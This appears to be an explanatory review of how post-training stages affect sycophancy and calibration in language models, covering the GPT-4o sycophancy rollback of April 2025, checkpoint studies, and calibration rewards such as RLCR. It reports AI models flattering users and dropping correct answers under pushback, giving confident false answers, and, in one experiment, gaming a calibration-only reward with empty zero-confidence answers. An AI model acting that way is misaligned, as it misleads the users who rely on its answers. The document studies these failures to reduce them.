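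The time limit explains less about what the model learned. The people whose judgements formed the task-specific reward had no time limit, yet training on that reward produced the largest increase in judges' errors on QuALITY, so giving raters more time may not be enough to fix the reward. Three minutes is also fairly generous for ordinary users. Wen and colleagues note that feedback from the public often comes from untrained people who spend about a minute on it.

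All three training experiments used chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, much weaker than current products. This could exaggerate the problem, since a model that cannot solve a task can gain approval only by seeming to have solved it. A stronger model can often earn the same reward with a correct answer, and a stronger reward model may recognise more mistakes. But a stronger model can also argue more convincingly for its wrong answers, and people have more trouble spotting errors in harder tasks. Shapira and colleagues found that their smallest and largest reward models rewarded agreement at similar rates, but even the largest was small by commercial standards. The formula for the optimum holds at any size, but the reward gaps and starting probabilities change with size, and these experiments did not measure either in a large commercial system.

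### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One public case comes from a large commercial system, though it lacks a controlled comparison. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

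OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a longer explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

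OpenAI did not publish the weights of its rewards, but a made-up example shows how much a small change in them can matter. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.4 points above agreement, and user ratings score agreement 1 point above a correction. With weights of 80% and 20%, the correction leads by 0.12. With 70% and 30%, agreement leads by 0.02. At $\beta = 0.1$, a model that started out agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 23% of the time under the first weighting and 55% under the second.

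The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and reported no test that removed only the new reward. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases. In the explanation's favour, the ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias towards agreement to be strongest in that arrangement.

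OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, but the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a weakness with the reward it was supposed to check. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a launch over such problems even when user trials looked good.

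## Finding which training stage does the damage

OpenAI had changed several parts of GPT-4o's training at once, so it could only offer an early assessment of which change had made the model sycophantic. A developer who saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage can investigate more directly by running the same test on the base model, the model after SFT, the model after preference fine-tuning, and the released version. If the score jumps between two checkpoints, the training between them is the likely cause.

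Such comparisons are difficult. Base models haven't learned to hold a conversation, so the test needs a prompt that works for every checkpoint, and Kim and Kang's results show that the prompt alone can change a model's token probabilities. Each stage also combines an algorithm, a dataset and a length of training, so a jump after SFT is evidence about that particular SFT run. Another developer's SFT data might have a different effect.

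### A temperature that repaired an RLHF model

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports an early comparison of calibration before and after RLHF. The researchers, at Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability the models assigned to each letter. In this format, the largest base model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. The versions with RLHF looked very poorly calibrated, but a single adjustment largely fixed this on three tests.

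The adjustment was to the temperature $T$, which controls how sharply a model's probabilities favour its top choice. The model gives each option $i$ a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At the usual temperature of $T = 1$, a model might give "Freiburg" 97% and "Berlin" 3%. Kadavath and colleagues used $T = 2.5$, which would change these figures to 80% and 20%. The order of the options stays the same. Every question gets the same correction, so it could work only because RLHF had exaggerated the model's confidence fairly uniformly.

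The formula for the RLHF optimum shows when a single temperature can undo the distortion. If raters are exactly as unsure as the reference model, optimisation raises the odds between two answers to the power $1 + 1/\beta$, and a temperature of $1 + 1/\beta$ reverses this. But if the reward also favours something unrelated to the model's uncertainty, such as agreement with the user, the distortion varies from question to question and no single temperature can remove it. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

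### The dispute over the GPT-4 plot

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) made the effect widely known with two calibration plots for multiple-choice questions, one from before post-training (all training after pretraining) and one from after. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model's matched much less well. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this result as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. But the plots compare only the start and end of post-training, so they can't separate the effect of SFT from that of RLHF.

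Some readers concluded that RLHF had damaged the model's knowledge of its own uncertainty. Others replied that the plots show token probabilities, which after RLHF reflect what the model chooses to say. If a model gives "Freiburg" an 80% chance of being right and has to name one city, it will be right most often by always saying "Freiburg". The plot would then show overconfidence even if the model could still report 80% when asked.

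On this second account, the model should retain some usable measure of uncertainty, and Kadavath's temperature result fits that prediction. Even if the prediction is right, anyone who relies on token probabilities or repeated samples loses a useful warning sign, and ordinary RLHF gives the model no precise incentive to state 80% instead of 95%.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether chat models could state the missing uncertainty. Token probabilities weren't available for most of these models, so the researchers asked each question ten times and used the share of samples that gave the most common answer as a measure of confidence. They compared this with the confidence the models stated when prompted, either for one guess or for their best guess out of four. The table gives ECE on science questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA. Their version of ECE may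 use squared gaps, so the figures are comparable only with one another.

| Model | SciQ: repeated answers | SciQ: stated, one guess | SciQ: stated, four guesses | TruthfulQA: repeated answers | TruthfulQA: stated, one guess | TruthfulQA: stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
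| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 |

Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than confidence estimated from repeated answers, especially when the model had to list alternatives, but the result depended heavily on how the model was asked. When GPT-3.5 gave one answer to each science question and stated its confidence in a separate turn, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.340, worse than with repeated answers.

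These results show that RLHF models can express more uncertainty than their repeated answers suggest, but they don't show that the token probabilities had lost that information. If all ten samples agree, the measured confidence is 100%, whether the underlying probability is 90% or 99.9%. Changing the temperature afterwards can't recover the difference, because 100% stays 100% at any temperature. Where Kumaran could read token probabilities directly, those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

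### SFT or preference fine-tuning?

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the stages separately in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* and attributed the damage to SFT. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on examples from either Alpaca, written by a GPT model, or OpenAssistant, written by volunteers. They measured the calibration of its token probabilities when it continued ordinary text, completed names in Wikipedia articles and answered MMLU questions. SFT generally made calibration worse, and more passes through the data increased the harm. Alpaca did more damage than the same number of OpenAssistant examples, perhaps because its answers are more alike. Adding RLHF with PPO to the Alpaca-trained model didn't significantly worsen ECE.

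The PPO run may have changed the model too little to do much harm. It used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Zhu and colleagues had found that LoRA limited the damage from SFT. PPO also started from a model whose calibration SFT had already impaired.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found nearly the opposite with three checkpoints of Mistral 7B. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. The base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated.

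They explain this through the training loss. Suppose a model must choose between two answers, and on a group of questions it gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

$$-0.6 \log 0.7 - 0.4 \log 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

If an overconfident model that is right 60% of the time lowered its confidence to 60%, its expected log loss would fall to 0.673. Pretraining should make such easy improvements, provided the model can predict before it starts writing how likely it is to give each answer. SFT uses the same loss, which is a proper scoring rule. DPO and the usual forms of reinforcement learning don't, and they can keep rewarding a move towards the preferred answer even after the model's probability for that answer exceeds the chance that it is correct.

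The two studies can be reconciled because the theory guarantees calibration only on questions similar to the training data, and only if training also lowers the loss on new examples. Training on an Alpaca example about writing an email does little to keep a model calibrated on Wikipedia names, and repeated passes through a small dataset can make the model overfit. SFT can therefore harm calibration in practice even though its loss is suitable.

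*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) isolates the effect of the algorithm more cleanly by training copies of Qwen3-4B on identical data with SFT, reinforcement learning or DPO. The SFT version had an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy but left AUROC at 0.809, and DPO followed a similar pattern. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so the result suggests that SFT can restore calibration afterwards. However, the training data covered all seven test benchmarks and included exercises in evaluating answers, which made it much more favourable than ordinary instruction data.

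### Near-certain errors and the chat template

Several newer studies confirm that calibration worsens between the base model and the released model. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found Llama 3.1 8B well calibrated on MMLU before post-training and significantly overconfident afterwards. *BaseCal* (2026) addresses this by using signals from the base model to calibrate its post-trained version. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in three ways. Instruction-tuned models did worse than base models each time, with or without a chat template, the standard formatting that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant.

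In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the chat template's effect by counting near-certain errors, which they define as wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. They asked three base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions. The post-trained models answered each question twice, once with the same bare prompt as the base model and once in their chat template.

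| Model | Base, bare prompt | Post-trained, bare prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

The changed weights therefore raised the number of near-certain errors even without the template. For Llama and Qwen, however, more than half of the increase appeared only when the template was added, so the counts don't clearly support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the weights account for most of it. Post-training is still responsible for the part that appeared with the template, because it taught the model how to respond to the template. The exact ratios are uncertain, since another table in the same paper gives 50 and 1,768 errors for the two versions of Qwen3 8B.

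Both SFT and preference optimisation seem to contribute to overconfidence. Huang and colleagues followed Llama 3.1 8B through SFT, DPO and RLVR. They found that SFT concentrated probability on fewer candidates for the first token, and preference optimisation then widened the top candidate's lead. They also changed the DPO objective to limit this lead. In training runs with several passes through the data, the limit reduced near-certain errors in Mistral 7B by up to 35.3% compared with standard DPO. Only the objective changed, so this is stronger evidence that DPO contributes than a before-and-after comparison.

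Their test of repeated sampling bears on the GPT-4 dispute. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers disagree in meaning, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51, about chance, in post-trained ones. The sampling settings may make this loss of uncertainty look more complete than it is. For their stability test, the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.7 and kept only the likeliest tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. If one token alone exceeds 90%, the model can't produce any other. If they measured semantic entropy with the same settings, the samples would have hidden many differences between a 91% and a 99% answer.

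In reasoning models, the result also depends on where in the chain of thought the evaluator measures confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that SFT gave the most useful confidence signal during reasoning, when a system might decide to stop early, while reinforcement learning gave the best signal for choosing among completed chains. An evaluator who measured confidence at only one of these points could blame the wrong training stage for harming calibration.

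### Sycophancy from base model to release

Sharma and colleagues showed that preference data reward agreement, and many researchers have since treated preference fine-tuning as the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this with SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tulu 3 8B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. They ran three tests:

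- SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in mathematics or medicine after the user objects, with rebuttals that become more elaborate.
- An opinion test by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model picks the view that fits the user's stated beliefs. A neutral model would score 50%.
- ELEPHANT measures how often advice validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

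Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tulu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
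| Opinion | Tulu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tulu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After SFT, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference fine-tuning. The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in four others. These results are evidence against the view that sycophancy begins with preference fine-tuning.

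The 92% figure understates the effect of the later stages because the SFT score includes sycophancy the base model already had. On the opinion test, Tulu 3's score rose by 12.7 points during SFT and by another 7.2 during DPO, so DPO accounted for more than a third of the total increase even though the SFT score was 92% of the DPO score. On SycEval, all three models scored lower after SFT than before any post-training. But SmolLM3 had an additional training stage between those two points, after which it scored only 24.5%, and SFT then more than doubled that score.

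After preference fine-tuning, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 went through a final RLVR stage, during which five of their six scores in the table rose. Most of the increases were small, but OLMo 3's opinion score rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, its largest change on that test. A reward for correct solutions doesn't obviously favour agreement with someone's political or philosophical views. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace the cause in the training data, because the RL datasets contain prompts and rewards but no model answers. The search for the stage that does the damage should therefore include training after preference fine-tuning.

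They did analyse the earlier datasets. For each model, they found a direction in its internal state that distinguished agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. Moving the state along this direction could change how sycophantic the model was, though OLMo 3 responded only weakly to a push towards sycophancy. They then measured how far the training examples pointed in this direction. SFT and preference examples had similar average scores in two of the three families, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were SFT datasets. Counting repeated passes, the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples.

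The number of examples is only a rough guide to their influence. DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so two highly sycophantic answers can cancel out, while a small difference repeated across many pairs can have a large effect. In all three families, the chosen answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones, so the preference data favoured agreement even though the overall scores often did not rise.

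### Separating influence from firmness

A model can abandon its answer either because the user influences it strongly or because it wasn't sure to begin with. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in 13 checkpoints from five model families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B", and compared the probabilities the models gave the option letters.

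Let $\hat a$ be the answer the model prefers without the suggestion, and $x$ the option that the suggestion names. The gap is the lead of $\hat a$ over $x$ in log-probability:

$$\mathrm{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat a) - \log p_0(x), \qquad \mathrm{gap}(s) = \log p(\hat a \mid s) - \log p(x \mid s),$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without a suggestion and $s$ is the suggestion. The push is the part of the lead that the suggestion removes:

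$$\mathrm{push} = \mathrm{gap}_0 - \mathrm{gap}(s).$$

A flip occurs when $x$ becomes the model's top answer, which requires the push to be at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a base model gives "Freiburg" a 60% probability and "Berlin" 20%, a gap of 1.1 in natural log-odds. Its released version gives them 96% and 1.5%, a gap of about 4.2. If a user suggests Berlin, and this shifts the log-odds toward Berlin by 1.5 in the base model and 3 in the released one, only the base model changes its answer. The released model would look less sycophantic, although the user's suggestion shifted its log-odds twice as far.

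Yao and colleagues found that post-training made models much firmer in this sense, multiplying the top answer's lead over the runner-up by between about 2 and 20, depending on the model and dataset. On MMLU, the released models' median probability for their own answer was between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. Firmness grew at every stage in OLMo 2, while in Tulu 3 it grew through SFT and DPO and then stopped growing. This fits the calibration studies that found both SFT and preference fine-tuning contribute to overconfidence.

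Every base model already deferred to suggestions in the prompt. The base models also ranked sources sensibly, so a professor's statement moved them more than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. The researchers tested ten such comparisons on four datasets, and the same source had more influence in the base model and its released version in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training strengthened the response to professors and users in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but hardly changed it in the Llama family.

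Much of the rise in an option's probability came from mentioning it. The neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of attributing B to a professor. A rise in B's probability is therefore weak evidence of deference unless the evaluator subtracts the effect of mentioning B.

The result was different in conversation, when the user replied to a correct answer with, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint gave way more often than its base model, no matter how firmly it held the answer. Even on the fifth of questions where they held their answers most firmly, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their correct answers. Tulu 3 gave way most after SFT and less after DPO, but OLMo 2 gave way more after every stage.

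When the user's reply named a wrong option, the post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came before the question, they switched on only 12% to 52%. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers, while Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up about a quarter. This test separates post-trained models from base models less clearly, because the Llama base model also switched on about half of its questions, however firm its original answers were. Base models may also keep an earlier answer partly because they tend to repeat text already in their context, so their resistance to a bare objection doesn't necessarily reflect confidence.

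This distinction explains part of the disagreement in earlier work. Researchers who put an opinion in the prompt tended to find sycophancy in base models, while those who challenged an assistant after it answered tended to find that post-training caused it. The distinction also helps explain why base models score so high on SycEval. That test uses detailed rebuttals, and the Llama base model that kept its answer after a bare objection often changed it once the user named another answer.

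### Do preferences still matter?

The effect of preference fine-tuning on sycophancy seems to depend on the training recipe. The checkpoint results are consistent with the theory of Shapira and colleagues, which predicts more agreement only where the reward favours it, so DPO could lower sycophancy in Tulu 3 and raise it in OLMo 2. Yao and colleagues also cite Blank and colleagues, who found that models' tendency to give way when challenged grew mainly during preference fine-tuning.

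Human preferences may also enter through SFT. Yang and colleagues point out that many of the SFT examples in these open datasets came from stronger commercial models that had already been through preference fine-tuning. A small model could learn to flatter from those examples without being trained on human comparisons. Choosing better SFT examples would still help, but the flattery could originate in another company's preference data.

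Experiments on open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters can thus show that SFT is enough to produce a sycophantic assistant, but not how much each training stage contributes to sycophancy in a commercial one. Differences in training recipe may be a larger obstacle than differences in size. Yao and colleagues repeated their test of suggestions in the prompt on models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that the suggestions had a similar effect and that post-training increased firmness by a similar amount, though their main results on conversation come from the smaller models. Commercial developers rarely disclose their training recipes, and none of these open-model studies tested a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings like the one OpenAI added to GPT-4o.

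A developer with access to the checkpoints could test directly whether a reward based on user ratings makes a model more sycophantic. It would train two copies from the same SFT checkpoint, using that reward for only one, and run the same sycophancy tests on both. If only the copy trained with the reward became more sycophantic, and repeated runs gave the same result, the developer would have much better evidence that the reward was responsible than OpenAI could offer after its April 2025 update.

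## Rewarding calibrated confidence where answers can be checked

When a question has a known answer, a program can check the model's reply without a rater. The developer can then base the reward on both whether the answer is right and how much confidence the reply states. Ordinary RLVR rewards only correctness, so stating doubt doesn't increase the reward.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

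Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong grading helps keep hallucinations, or plausible false statements, common in chat models. They first explain why pretrained models hallucinate at all. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can do no better than spread its probability over the possible dates, nearly all of which are wrong. The researchers estimate how often this happens with a method of Alan Turing's, in which the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next fact is missing from the sample. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

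Later training could in principle remove these errors. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make a false statement. But when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

They blame the tests developers use to compare models, many of which reward guessing in the same way as RLVR. Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 questions out of 100. One abstains on the rest and scores 50. The other guesses on the rest, gets 10 right and scores 60. A leaderboard would rank the second model higher, even though it gave 40 false answers.

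Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025, including MMLU-Pro, the software test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors but only 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, so here too, admitting ignorance could score lower than making up an answer.

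### A penalty that sets a threshold

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. A right answer still scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0, but a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a threshold stated in the question. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model should answer when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstain when it is below. Suppose a model is 60% sure that Zermelo died in Freiburg.

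| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for a 60% guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the third row, but its formula gives 3.) School and university entrance exams have long used such penalties. Earlier hallucination tests used them too, but mostly without telling the model how large they were. Kalai and colleagues think it is important to state the threshold. Otherwise, a model that answers often and one that answers rarely are each best under some penalty, and developers would have to agree on which penalty is right. With a stated threshold, one model can do best at every setting by adjusting when it answers, which they call "behavioral calibration". They also want the penalties added to the benchmarks that developers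 already compete on, since those would outnumber a separate hallucination test.

The logic is sound, but there is less evidence that benchmark grading causes much of the guessing in real models. The paper has no experiment in which a change in grading made a model guess less. The argument also shows that the grading rewards guessing, but not how much. Withholding a guess that has a 5% chance of being right lowers the expected score by only 0.05 points, so a developer could train a model to withhold its worst guesses with little effect on its leaderboard rank. The incentive is stronger on multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average.

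Reward models can also encourage overconfidence. Those that Fein and colleagues tested scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged ones, and changing how benchmarks are graded would not remove that bias. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") omit hedges, clarifying questions and answers that leave out a doubtful detail, and treat small errors the same as dangerous falsehoods. Giving the model a search engine doesn't avoid the problem, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search fails.

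In RLVR, however, the argument needs no assumption about how much developers care about leaderboards, because the right-or-wrong grade is itself the training reward.

### A reward for accuracy and honest confidence

RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the method of Damani and colleagues, has the model write an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

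$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

The first term is the usual RLVR reward, and the second subtracts the answer's Brier score. At 90% confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. At 20% confidence, a right answer gets 0.36 and a wrong one gets −0.04.

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected Brier score is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. The expected reward is therefore

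$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the model's expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. If the model is 60% sure of "Freiburg" and reports 60%, its expected reward is 0.36. If it reports 95% instead, its expected reward falls to $0.36 - 0.35^2 \approx 0.24$. If it answers "Berlin", of which it is 40% sure, and reports 40%, its expected reward is only 0.16.

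The correctness term is essential because the Brier term alone can reward a false answer more than an honest attempt. Under the Brier term, an answer that has a 60% chance of being correct and is given with 60% confidence has an expected reward of $-0.6 \times 0.4 = -0.24$. If the model instead says with zero confidence that Zermelo died on the Moon, its reward is 0, the highest possible. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model that had already learned to answer questions through RLVR. The model began giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which reduced its accuracy to 0% but gave it a calibration error of 0.

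Even with a reward for correctness, some proper scoring rules can favour an answer that is certain to be wrong over a real attempt. The logarithmic score can do this because it penalises confident errors without limit, so no fixed reward for correctness can always outweigh the penalty. In a small test, a model had to predict which of five outcomes would come next after seeing at most five earlier draws. When trained with the logarithmic score, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, whereas with the Brier score it continued to make predictions and was right 34.4% of the time. On ordinary question answering, the logarithmic version did not fall back on invalid answers and performed only slightly worse than RLCR.

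### Results inside and outside the training subjects

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained two sets of models from the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 7B. One set trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of source text. The researchers removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, removed both from another third, and left both in the rest, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The other set trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. They then tested each model in its training subject and on five or six other datasets, which included trivia, obscure facts, common-sense questions and graduate-level science.

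| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA: RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: RLVR and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
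| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics: RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics: RLVR and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR was about as accurate as RLVR and far better calibrated. After training on HotpotQA, the RLVR model's stated confidence was almost useless because it was nearly always between 90% and 100% and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The model's ECE on HotpotQA improved during training only because its accuracy rose towards its confidence. On other subjects, where accuracy hardly changed, its ECE got worse.

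The classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answer is right. It matched RLCR's calibration in mathematics and ranked the answers better. RLCR did better on unfamiliar subjects, perhaps because the model that works out an answer has more information about the answer's weak points than an outside judge. But RLCR's ECE of 0.21 outside HotpotQA is still large. When the researchers sampled the same question repeatedly, the model also gave high confidence to contradictory answers, and on unfamiliar datasets these confidences often added up to more than 100%.

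Before stating its confidence, the RLCR model writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with its answer. When the researchers told the trained model to skip this analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the RLVR model to write a similar analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Running a short round of SFT on such analyses before reinforcement learning in mathematics improved calibration further but reduced accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

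RLCR also produced better calibration than RLVR in two other models, though the size of the improvement varied. On HotpotQA, OLMo 2 7B had an ECE of 0.09 after RLCR and 0.38 after RLVR, while Qwen3 8B had 0.23 and 0.36. AUROC after RLCR was only 0.58 for both models.

### Training on the threshold itself

A developer could also train a model directly on the scoring scheme of Kalai and colleagues. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Qwen3 4B on mathematics problems. For each problem, they drew a random threshold between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty to wrong answers. The trained model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. It refused too many questions even when wrong answers carried no penalty, and still gave some wrong answers at the strictest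 setting.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to a noisy training signal. The size of the penalties may be part of the reason. At a threshold of 0.99, a wrong answer loses 99 points, so a few strict prompts can outweigh all the others.

Their second method has the model state a confidence $q$, and applies the threshold afterwards. The system shows the answer if $q$ is at least $t$ and abstains otherwise. They also rescaled the scores to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for abstaining, which keeps the same threshold but limits the penalty. The reward is the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For thresholds up to $q$ the system answers, and for higher ones it abstains, so a right answer earns

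$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = q + (q - q^2) = 2q - q^2,$$

and a wrong one earns $-q + (q - q^2) = -q^2$. These are exactly the rewards in RLCR, since $1-(1-q)^2 = 2q - q^2$. A model trained with RLCR is therefore learning to do well under every threshold at once, and the user can choose one later without retraining it.

A reward with a single fixed threshold teaches a model less about calibration. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong one. When they then asked for its confidence on HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.31, only slightly better than with RLVR. This reward favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so it doesn't train the model to distinguish 60% confidence from 95%.

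Wu and colleagues also tested a third source of confidence, the PPO critic, which doesn't require the model to state a number. The critic is a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward an answer will get. When the reward is correctness, its prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right. The table compares the methods on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts unrelated to the training data. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE.

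| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy | Error | AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | Error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, original | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| Trained to state confidence | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 3.1% | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |

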